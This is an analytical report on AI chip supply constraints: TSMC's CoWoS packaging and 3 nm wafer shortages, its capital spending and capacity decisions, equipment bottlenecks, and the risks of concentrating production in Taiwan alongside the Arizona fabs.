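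Price was the main obstacle to CoWoS in the phone market. An executive at Qualcomm told Chiang that the company would pay one cent per square millimetre, but CoWoS cost seven. For a 100 mm² phone chip, that meant $7 instead of $1. TSMC developed a cheaper method called InFO, which helped it win Apple's business, and CoWoS remained a small business. At seven cents per square millimetre, the 2,500 mm² of packaging for an accelerator comes to $175, a tiny fraction of the $30,000 or more that an H100 card sold for. Chiang's figure is old and modern packages are harder to make, but the comparison shows why AI companies were willing to pay for packaging that phone makers had rejected.

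### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2025

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the available figures are outside estimates. TrendForce estimated the capacity at nearly 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, up 150% in a year, according to TechPowerUp. That implies about 16,000 at the end of 2023. The table compares these figures and TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2025, reported by SemiMedia, with those of Nenni, in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, and of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm.

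| End of year | TrendForce | Nenni | DIGITIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 16,000 | 13,000–16,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | nearly 40,000 | 35,000–40,000 | no figure |
| 2025 (forecast) | 75,000–80,000 | 65,000–75,000 | over 65,000 |

These estimates put growth over two years at four to six times. They may share sources within the supply chain, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, but they fit TSMC's public description of a doubling in both 2024 and 2025.

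Early forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity were far too low. In July 2023, 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* relayed reports that TSMC planned to expand from 8,000 wafers a month to between 14,500 and 16,600 by the end of 2024. Its actual capacity by then was probably more than twice that. In May 2024, TSMC set a target of more than quadrupling its 2023 capacity by the end of 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026*. Based on the estimates in the table, it reached that target about a year early.

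The number of accelerators grew more slowly than the number of wafers because packages became larger. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes CoWoS-L, a new version of CoWoS whose first product had an interposer 3.5 times the largest area that can be exposed at once, or about 2,900 mm². Only about 16 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, though each package can do more computing than an H100.

### How TSMC and its partners added capacity

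During the shortage, TSMC had a large new packaging plant that it had yet to fill with machines. The plant opened in Zhunan in June 2023 and was bigger than all of TSMC's other packaging plants together. Patel and colleagues thought its cleanroom could eventually handle a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. TSMC also moved some InFO work from its Longtan plant to southern Taiwan, and TrendForce reported that it had placed urgent orders with equipment suppliers. Some idle InFO machines could do CoWoS steps such as plating and grinding.

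In August 2024 TSMC bought a factory from Innolux, a maker of display panels, for NT$17 billion. Converting a building is faster than constructing one, but TrendForce reported in *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) that this one was due to begin only small-scale production by the end of 2025. Most of the growth up to that point therefore probably came from Zhunan and other existing sites. TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said that a new CoWoS plant now took one and a half to two years to build, down from three to five, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025).

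Specialist assemblers took on part of the packaging work. The largest are Taiwan's ASE, which owns another packaging firm, SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. In 2023 Nvidia began ordering from Amkor and from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. That August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had approved additional CoWoS suppliers and expected supply to rise every quarter through the following year, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

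Outsourcing eased the shortage slightly, but most of the new packaging capacity came from TSMC's own expansion. DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the total for the two firms and TSMC. It estimated that only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2025 would use outsourced packaging. TSMC mainly outsources simpler products, although TrendForce reported in 2026 that outside firms had started on the harder step of attaching chips to the interposer wafer.

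Supply grew as Wei had forecast, but the shortage continued past the end of 2024, when he had expected relief. H100s became easier to get, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needed the larger CoWoS-L packages. In late 2024 orders still far exceeded what TSMC could package, according to TechPowerUp, even though capacity had doubled. In June 2026 TrendForce relayed an estimate that the gap between supply and demand was still about 20%.

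### What the episode predicts for wafers

TSMC can expand packaging faster than it can add leading-edge wafer capacity. A new packaging plant takes one and a half to two years to build, can use older equipment, and may fit into a converted display factory. A leading-edge fab needs EUV machines and takes three to five years to reach full output. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor can't relieve a wafer shortage because they don't make processors. Only another foundry could take over wafer production, and the chips would first need a costly redesign.

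A wafer shortage, however, could be eased by taking capacity from other products, which was not an option for packaging in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, leaving few other customers to take supply from, but only about 12% of its 3 nm to 5 nm wafers. TSMC could in principle double the wafer supply for accelerators by taking another 12% of output from phones, PCs and other products. This would take months instead of years, but it would work only once or twice before AI companies were competing mainly with each other. The 12% figure is also an average across nodes. Most accelerators in 2025 still used the 5 nm family, so a move to 3 nm could create a shortage at that node while older lines had spare capacity.

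The H100 shortage illustrates how buyers and suppliers behave when chips are scarce. Buyers hoarded chips, Nvidia favoured some customers over others, and demand outgrew a forecast that had seemed generous. Idle fabs also made a future wafer shortage easy to overlook. On the July 2023 call at which Wei promised to double CoWoS capacity, TSMC said its capital spending for the year would be near the bottom of its planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion. It expected AI processors to make up only a low-teens percentage of its revenue within five years.

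## The 3-nanometre wafer shortage of 2026 and TSMC's spending decisions

TSMC began selling chips from its 3 nm node, N3, in 2023. For the first few years most of them went into phones and PCs, and the main customers were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. AI companies mostly stayed on the older 5 nm family. In 2026 the leading accelerator designers all wanted N3 wafers, and TSMC could not make enough.

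### Why accelerator designers moved to N3 together

AMD and Google moved their AI chips to N3 early. According to Chiam and colleagues, AMD used it for the MI350X, and Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production on it during 2025. Nvidia moved from the 5 nm family to N3 with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and Amazon started producing Trainium3 wafers in early 2026. AMD's next accelerator, the MI400, uses the newer 2 nm node, N2, for its main computing dies but still needs N3 for other dies in the package.

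Limits on die size and electricity probably explain most of the move. Accelerator dies can hardly get any larger, so a designer who wants more arithmetic units needs denser circuits or more dies. A new node also does the same work with less electricity, which matters in a data centre with a fixed power supply. TSMC's targets for a future node, A14, are typical of these improvements. It should use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area.

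A company planning a 2026 accelerator two or three years in advance would have had good reason to choose N3, and so would its competitors. N3's successor, N2, entered volume production only in late 2025 and supplied 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Large dies also lose the most yield to the defects of a new node. Phone and PC customers had already bought N3 wafers through its difficult early years, and TSMC had simplified the process.

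Accelerators are only part of the demand. Nvidia's Vera processor, which controls Rubin GPUs, also uses N3, as do the switches that link the GPUs and some of the chips that drive optical cables. AI agents also need many ordinary processors to run code and handle data. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said this was adding to demand for leading-edge silicon, and that nearly all the companies designing such processors were TSMC customers.

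### Who gets the N3 wafers

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues published a model of how TSMC would divide its N3 output. In the model, AI products, including processors and networking chips, took just under 60% in 2026, and phones and PCs took most of the rest. The projected AI share rose to 86% in 2027, even though TSMC was adding capacity. Part of the increase came from phone makers moving to N2, which the shortage was probably speeding up. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some production steps to other fabs.

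Phones were the obvious source of more wafers for AI chips. Expensive memory was pushing up phone prices, and SemiAnalysis expected sales to fall by a little over 10%, although phone companies had placed orders in expectation of slight growth. The model assigned 437,000 N3 wafers to phones in 2026. This was no more than about 41% of N3 output, so AI's share must have been at least 630,000 wafers. If TSMC moved a quarter of the phone wafers, about 109,000, to AI chips, the supply of AI wafers would rise by about a sixth at most. By 2027, there would be few phone wafers left to move.

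TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter but rose by 10% in the third, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call. These figures do not show a collapse in phone orders, but they cover all nodes, including new phone chips on N2, so phone makers may still have given up some N3 wafers.

### The missing GPUs

SemiAnalysis estimates that those 109,000 wafers would produce 700,000 Rubin GPUs, or only 6.4 per wafer. A wafer would produce 30 GPUs with two dies of the largest size if every die worked, and 18 at a 60% yield.

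The other N3 chips in a Rubin system could explain part of the difference. A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, the same ratio as in Nvidia's Blackwell systems, would use about 11 wafers at 6.4 GPUs per wafer. Its 144 GPU dies would need four wafers at a 60% yield. The processors would need one more if each were also a die of the largest size, and another hundred such dies for switches and networking would take fewer than three. Even these generous assumptions leave more than three wafers unaccounted for.

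An average yield of about 41% would account for the remainder. But in the same model a wafer produces about 14 TPUs, so a yield that low is less likely unless the TPU's dies are much smaller than Rubin's. Or the model may count only GPUs finished by the end of 2026, leaving out wafers still in production. Much of the gap remains unexplained without the model's assumptions about die size and yield, so the 700,000 figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

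### What TSMC spent and when

TSMC had little room to expand N3 in 2026 because its capital spending had stalled several years earlier. Spending jumped in 2021, when the pandemic had made chips scarce and the company had high hopes for 5G. It then stayed roughly flat and, as Stratechery pointed out, fell in both 2023 and 2024, while the hyperscalers were starting to spend heavily on AI. In 2025 it rose 37% to $41 billion, from an implied total of about $30 billion in 2024, and passed its previous peak.

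TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, then raised the range in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. The midpoint of the new range is about 50% above the 2025 figure. Wei attributed the July increase to rising demand, with customers pressing for more capacity, and to higher prices for chipmaking machines. Because of those higher prices, some of the extra money buys no extra wafers. TSMC allocated 70% to 80% of the budget to advanced process nodes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

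In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but kept its capital spending plan unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. TSMC gave no spending figure for 2027. Analysts' forecasts for that year averaged $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, and that he was really planning for 2028 and 2029. TSMC does not normally expand a node once it has reached its target capacity, but it has made an exception for N3. The table gives the plans it announced in October.

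| N3 fab | State in October 2026 | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | building complete, machines going in | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | newly announced | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | plan on schedule | 2028 |

Each of these fabs will need another year or two after its start date to reach full output. Until then, TSMC depends mainly on higher productivity and on converting 5 nm machines to N3. But conversion also removes capacity that AI companies need, because Nvidia's Blackwell uses the 5 nm family and was still due to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% in the second quarter to 33% in the third, while the 5 nm family's share fell from 33% to 28%.

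Reports of the October call differ on what TSMC expects next. According to 박, the company said supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, but that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept building. The warning about 2027 is therefore better read as a serious concern than as a firm forecast.

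TSMC is building faster than it used to. Its total capacity has historically grown by 5% to 10% a year. By October 2026 it had nearly 20 fabs under construction, and it expected to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027. More N2 capacity would reduce demand for N3 if phone makers and AMD moved more of their products to N2.

### Thompson's argument about TSMC's caution

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that TSMC's caution was limiting the growth of AI and that only competition would change it. The argument has six premises:

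1. The big cloud companies could have sold more AI computing than they had. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all described demand running ahead of their capacity.
2. They were short of chips, and not of electricity.
3. The supply of chips in 2026 depended on TSMC's investment several years earlier, which had hardly grown.
4. TSMC's caution was rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for fabs and machines, and they continue when orders stop. Building too much could ruin the company, while building too little only costs it some extra profit.
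5. Cloud companies bear most of the cost of a shortage, because they lose the sales. They cannot get TSMC to take that risk back just by asking for more wafers.
6. A strong rival would change TSMC's calculation, because a customer it turned away might leave for good. The rival's own fabs would also add to supply.

Thompson concluded that cloud companies and chip designers should pay to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative to TSMC. They had avoided this because getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and a cheaper wafer saves little when the chip is a small part of a system's cost.

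The weakest of the factual premises is that electricity was not a limit, which rests largely on Wei's account of what cloud companies had told him. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that by June Wei was describing bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, roughly twice its planned capital expenditure for the year, so a lack of money did not cause its restraint.

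### A simple model of how much to build

A standard model of investment under uncertainty shows why a foundry and its customers would choose different amounts of capacity. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose capacity for one wafer costs $8,000, whether or not anyone orders the wafer, and the foundry sells each wafer for $20,000. Demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 wafers and a standard deviation of 30.

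The foundry should keep adding capacity as long as the next unit has more than a 40% chance of selling. That unit costs $8,000 whether or not it sells and brings in $20,000 if it does, so it breaks even at 8,000 ÷ 20,000, or 40%. The foundry therefore builds enough to cover demand 60% of the time, which is about 108 wafers.

Now suppose the buyer earns $100,000 from each wafer. If the buyer owned the fab, it would add capacity until the chance of using the next unit fell to 8%. It would therefore build enough capacity for about 142 wafers, which would cover demand 92% of the time.

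| | Foundry's choice | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 108 | 142 |
| Chance of a shortage | 40% | 8% |
| Average unmet demand | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Average idle capacity | 16 | 43 |

The model supports Thompson's claim that caution can be sensible for TSMC and expensive for everyone else, since a well-run foundry in the model leaves some customers short 40% of the time. The gap between the capacity the foundry chooses and the capacity its customers want depends on how uncertain demand is. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 30, the foundry would choose 104 and its customers 121. By giving TSMC better information about demand, its inspections of data centres and power supplies may therefore bring its choice closer to what customers want, as well as protect it from false orders.

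The model gives less support to the claim that only a rival can solve the problem. If the foundry expanded its capacity from 108 to 142 wafers, it would sell about 7.5 more wafers on average and lose around $127,000, because most of the new capacity would usually be idle. Its customers would gain nearly $600,000, so they could cover the foundry's loss several times over by paying in advance or guaranteeing to pay for unused capacity. Such contracts would move the risk to the companies that benefit from the extra wafers, without anyone having to build a rival to TSMC. But customers would have to pay for the unused capacity if AI demand fell, and some of the largest sources of demand are AI developers that still depend on investors.

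Competition could also lead TSMC to build either more or less capacity. If turning away a customer cost the foundry another $12,000 in future profit because the customer moved to a rival, it would build about 120 units of capacity. If the rival instead forced the price of a wafer down to $15,000, and the foundry lost no future business, it would build only about 98. Total supply could still grow, since the rival would have fabs of its own.

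Events since January are some evidence against Thompson's "only". When the article appeared, TSMC planned to increase spending by about 32% in 2026. It later raised the planned increase to about 50%, before any rival had taken a large share of its AI business. Wei attributed the change to demand, pressure from customers and the price of machines. But he also said that TSMC considers competition in every such decision, and he said in October that it did not intend to leave business for others. The prospect of competition may have had some effect on TSMC's spending before any rival had much to sell.

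TSMC's position was still very strong. Supply-chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) described the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. Its spending was also still growing more slowly than the hyperscalers'.

### The danger of idle fabs

TSMC's spending jump in 2021 had left it with idle 5 nm lines by 2023, which gave it reason to be careful. Thompson is right that TSMC underestimated AI, but the company would have had to build more lines based on a forecast while some of its existing ones were idle.

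TSMC is now investing much larger sums. Wei said that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster" for the company. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then. Even a temporary dip would be costly, because a fab begun in 2026 might reach full output just as orders fell.

Wei also explained why he does not add up what customers ask for. Every chief executive is ambitious and sincerely believes the company's forecast, he said, but they cannot all win the same market. As he put it, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC makes its own lower estimate to avoid building capacity for several winners when there may be only one. If the whole market grows faster than expected, that lower estimate leaves everyone short of chips.

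Heavy losses at TSMC would also hurt its customers, who have nowhere else to make most of their leading chips, because the company would cut spending on the next node. Customers may still want TSMC to be less cautious than it is now, but they would not want it to build for the most optimistic forecast.

### The shortage of chipmaking machines

In December 2026, at a ceremony for TSMC's fifth fab in Arizona, Wei gave another explanation for the shortage. He told customers that he had no more wafers to share and blamed equipment suppliers, saying "they did not give us enough tools". He pointed out the heads of ASML and Lam Research and an executive from Applied Materials in the audience, and told customers to pressure them instead. The crowd laughed, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML*, but Wei ended by saying seriously that deliveries were still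 falling short.

Wei had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, and TSMC's earlier statements were milder. In its July call, the company said it expected no bottleneck in its expansion because it had planned its orders with suppliers well in advance. In its October call, it described the supply of machines as tight. TSMC's quarterly capital expenditure fell from $15.7 billion to $13.8 billion between the two calls. Late deliveries could explain the fall, although the timing of large payments often varies.

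Other evidence supports the complaint. ASML has said it will be unable to make enough machines to meet demand through 2028, and TechSpot cited an October Reuters report that the company was trying to assemble its EUV systems faster. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. SemiAnalysis's early estimate was that an N3 fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would need around 20 EUV machines. Improvements have since lowered that number, but each new N3 fab still requires a large order of machines.

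The limit on N3 production seems to have shifted during 2026 from cleanroom space to the machines that go into it. TSMC's second Arizona fab was at this stage in October.

The machine shortage weakens Thompson's case in the short run. If ASML can make only a fixed number of EUV systems, a rival foundry has to take some that TSMC could have used, and would probably get fewer good wafers from them while it was learning. More foundries would then spread production among more companies without adding much to the total. Analysts have already asked TSMC whether competitors might take its place in ASML's queue.

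The machine shortage could be a long-term result of the caution that Thompson criticises. ASML and its suppliers need years to expand, and they also risk being left with idle factories. They had less reason to prepare for a boom when TSMC, their most important leading-edge customer, cut its spending in 2023 and 2024. TSMC or its rivals could help ease the shortage by ordering earlier and committing to more machines.

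### Why TSMC rations wafers

In July an analyst asked Wei why TSMC did not charge more for its wafers. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed and needed only enough profit to keep expanding. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's gross margin that quarter was 67.7%.

This policy has a practical basis, since higher prices could not have produced many more wafers in 2026 without more fabs and machines. They would mainly have moved money from customers to TSMC and wafers from phone makers to AI companies. TSMC would then have depended more on AI, with fewer other customers to fill its lines if demand for accelerators fell.

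A steep price increase would also make customers more willing to pay for a second version of their next chip, made at Samsung or Intel. Customers can more easily buy ordinary memory from several suppliers, so memory makers risk less by charging as much as buyers will pay.

TSMC raises prices gradually and expects its profitability to improve in the long run. It also has to choose who gets the wafers. Wei said the company works with customers to balance the supply of GPUs, other accelerators and ordinary processors, since an AI system needs a mix of them. A price increase alone might not achieve this balance, because each designer would bid for its own chips without knowing whether the matching parts would be available.

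Keeping prices low helps the customers that get wafers today, but it also gives TSMC less reason to risk building capacity for those that do not, a drawback Wei did not mention. In the capacity model, a foundry that charges $20,000 a wafer builds capacity of 108. If it could charge $40,000 without losing orders, it would build 125, because it would lose more money on each missed sale.

### What was limiting supply in late 2026

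Leading-edge wafers are the most likely limit on accelerator production in late 2026, though the evidence is not conclusive. In December, TSMC was still telling customers that it had no spare wafers. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50% above supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

There is also a strong case that packaging was the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis thought in March that it was becoming less of a problem, but in July Wei said TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival method, EMIB, because it would let customers use more TSMC wafers. Taken literally, his remarks mean that there was not enough packaging capacity for all the finished processors. Larger packages add to the pressure on capacity. By October TSMC was mass-producing some with five times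 the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and developing versions with nine and 14 times that area.

TSMC's inventory fell from 87 days' worth in the second quarter to 82 in the third, which the company attributed to higher wafer shipments. This suggests that packaging was not the main limit for the whole industry, since unpackaged processors should then have piled up, as they did in 2023. The inventory figure is imperfect evidence, because it covers every kind of chip and customers may hold their own stock. TSMC's decision to build four more N3 fabs also suggests that it expects wafers to remain scarce after packaging has expanded.

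Memory was also in very short supply. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers could not be sure of getting supply even at those prices (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). There was little spare high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for anyone who managed to get extra wafers. However, high prices for ordinary memory do not show that a lack of HBM was holding up accelerators, since buyers usually secure HBM under separate contracts.

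Several cheaper parts were also scarce. Wei said TSMC was short of testing machines because new products needed so much more testing. Power-management chips were in short supply even though they use technology decades older than N3, because AI data centres need so many of them. In October an analyst said networking lasers were scarce too. However, TSMC's teams reported that data-centre construction and power supplies in the United States were in good shape.

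The main limit can also differ from one company to another. A designer with plenty of wafers may be waiting for CoWoS packaging, while one that can use EMIB instead may be waiting for N3 wafers. Once Tainan and Arizona begin adding N3 output in 2027, memory could become the main limit for the industry as a whole. Micron's first new fab in Idaho, for example, will not start processing wafers until around the middle of that year.

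## TSMC's Arizona fabs and the dependence on Taiwan

Two of the four 3 nm fabs TSMC is adding are outside Taiwan, in Arizona and Japan. They will start to ease the wafer shortage in 2027. They also address an older worry, that most of the world's advanced processors come from an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Arizona is the bigger project, and TSMC plans to make several generations of processors and package them there.

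### TSMC's share of the market

People often confuse TSMC's share of the most advanced processors with its share of all foundry revenue, which covers every chip that foundries make for other companies, including cheap parts for power supplies. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Focus Taiwan reported full-year shares for TSMC of 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* put TSMC at 73% for the first quarter of 2026.

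The usual figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips (advanced processors, not memory) is "over 90%". One source is *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. It estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2019. That estimate is old, and it covers the capacity of factories in Taiwan, not TSMC's sales. The same two organisations later put Taiwan's share at 69% for 2022, with the rest in South Korea.

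A rough calculation puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue from advanced chips (7 nm and newer) at about 81% to 93% in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's total revenue that quarter was $40.2 billion, and 77% of its wafer revenue came from these chips. If wafers bring in about 85% of total revenue, TSMC earned about $26 billion from advanced wafers. Samsung and SMIC, its main rivals at these nodes, had combined foundry revenue of about $6.3 billion. The 81% figure assumes that all of their revenue came from advanced chips, and the 93% figure assumes that half of Samsung's and a tenth of SMIC's did.

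This excludes processors that Intel makes for itself. A company can also make the most chips on a node without being the first to reach it. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC.

### How production became so concentrated

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make only chips designed by other companies. Intel and Samsung also sell chips or devices of their own, so a customer that uses their fabs may be helping a competitor. Apple, for example, moved its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC in the 2010s, while Samsung was its main rival in phones. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC still describes itself as a dedicated foundry and links its growth to customers' trust.

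High volume then made TSMC better at manufacturing. Each wafer gives engineers more data about defects, so a foundry that makes more wafers can usually raise its yield faster. Better yields attract more orders, which pay for the next node. GlobalFoundries, once a leading competitor, gave up developing 7 nm in 2018 because it could not justify the cost. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's capital spending was nearly five times the revenue of Samsung's foundry business, although Samsung can also spend profits from its memory business.

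AI has increased TSMC's advantage over other foundries. TSMC's revenue grew by about 36% in 2025, while its competitors' combined revenue grew by 8%. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* attributes the difference to TSMC's large volume at advanced nodes, its price increases and its ability to package AI chips itself.

Being close to researchers and suppliers helps keep TSMC's production concentrated in Taiwan. On its April 2026 call, TSMC said it reserves land there for its newest node because the people ramping up production need to work closely with its researchers. Suppliers of chemicals and parts and packaging companies such as ASE have also gathered near the fabs. A fab built elsewhere has to do without some of this help or pay to recreate it.

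### What could stop production in Taiwan

War is the most serious danger. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that Chinese missiles could easily destroy Taiwan's chip industry without an invasion. Even undamaged fabs would not run for long, because they depend on spare parts, chemicals and technical support from the United States, Japan and Europe.

A blockade could stop production without any fighting near the fabs. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and in recent years it has kept only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, its main fuel for electricity. Conflict in the Middle East caused a milder version of this problem in 2026 by disrupting gas shipments. TSMC told investors in April that Taiwan's government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more. Electricity is a concern in normal times too. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co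 Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he worried about having enough power in Taiwan to keep expanding.

Earthquakes are far more likely but have done limited damage so far. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and lost about NT$3 billion (about $90 million). Another in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Both losses were tiny for a company of its size, though an earthquake directly beneath one of its main sites could do much more harm.

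The 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year halt at every foundry in Taiwan would cost makers of electronic devices about $490 billion in sales, nearly 12 times the foundries' own revenue at the time. The estimate assumed that no one else could replace the chips. If the halt were permanent, building replacement foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

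The estimate covers only device sales, not war damage, sanctions or the loss of AI services, and it predates the AI boom. The replacement cost now looks much too low, since TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona for a minority of its advanced capacity. Later events have made the trade body's figures look low, even though it was seeking subsidies for American fabs and had reason to stress the danger.

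### The silicon shield

Some people argue that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, and they call this protection the "silicon shield". China's electronics factories need Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt China too. The United States needs the same chips, which gives it a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

The main objection is that China's claim to Taiwan is political, and leaders who see unification as a national duty may accept a severe recession to achieve it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was its largest gas customer.

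American export controls have also reduced what China would lose if TSMC were destroyed. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and later rules barred it from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers. Thompson wants to reverse part of this policy by letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to China's own fabs. He argues that if the United States alone had AI of decisive military value, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC.

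His plan would give Chinese AI developers more compute, which the controls are meant to prevent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called selling advanced Nvidia chips to China a big mistake. The two disagree mainly about whether it is more dangerous for China to have more powerful AI or to have less to lose from a war.

*Broken Nest* (2021), by McKinney and Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that China could not hope to capture them intact. The threat may not add much deterrence, because captured fabs would be of little use without foreign suppliers. It would also put at risk the industry that Taiwan would need for its recovery after a war.

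Many people in Taiwan worry that moving production to Arizona could weaken American interest in defending the island. Any such effect should be small for years, because most of TSMC's advanced capacity will stay in Taiwan. It is hard to tell how much Taiwan's chip industry has contributed to peace so far, since American military power and the difficulty of landing an army on the island also deter an attack.

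### The Arizona fabs

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. Its planned investment in Arizona rose to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion.

| Arizona site | Process | Latest reported state | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | in production | since late 2024 |
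| Second fab | 3 nm | building complete, machines going in | planned for third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | under construction, machines due from September 2027 | planned by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | site preparation | no public date |
| Fifth fab | more advanced than A16 | groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | no public date |
| First TSMC packaging fab | advanced packaging | permit applications in January 2026 | no public date |

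A16 is a version of the 2 nm family that delivers power through the back of the chip. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) gave the date for the third fab's machines and reported that site work for the fourth had begun. With its new campus, TSMC also plans to make A14, the node after 2 nm, in Arizona, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

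The most recent $100 billion is still a plan. Wei said it would probably pay for at least four more fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule because the timing would depend on the market. TSMC has also sent a team to look at sites in Texas, 张 reported in October.

In 2022 TSMC planned to start 3 nm production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, then pushed the date back to 2028. Strong demand led it to bring the start forward to the second half of 2027 and then, in October 2026, to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC originally expected the first two fabs to make more than 600,000 wafers a year at full output, or about 50,000 a month.

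Manufacturing quality seems to be good. Wei said in January that the density of defects in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's.

### The cost of making chips in Arizona

Fabs outside Taiwan still cost TSMC more to build and run. It expected them to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. Two percent of its 2026 revenue is about $3.5 billion. The reduction includes the effect of fabs in Japan and Germany, so Arizona accounts for only part of it.

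The reduction in TSMC's gross margin looks small because its fabs abroad still make a small share of its output. If they brought in 5% of revenue, for example, a two-point reduction would mean that their margin was about 40 points below the rest of the company's. Some of that gap comes from the cost of starting up new fabs, and it should shrink as the Arizona site grows.

Taiwan News reported that the profit of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary fell 99%, from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third. By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits again, according to Chen.

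AI companies can easily afford the higher cost of chips made in Arizona. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that they cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 18 accelerators, the silicon in each one costs about $1,100. A 20% increase would add about $220 to the cost of a product that may sell for $30,000.

### Packaging the Arizona chips

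Nvidia and TSMC showed their first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still needed packaging to become finished accelerators. According to Stratechery, in early 2026 TSMC had to send Arizona's chips to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore have cut off Arizona's usable dies from the plants that turned them into accelerators.

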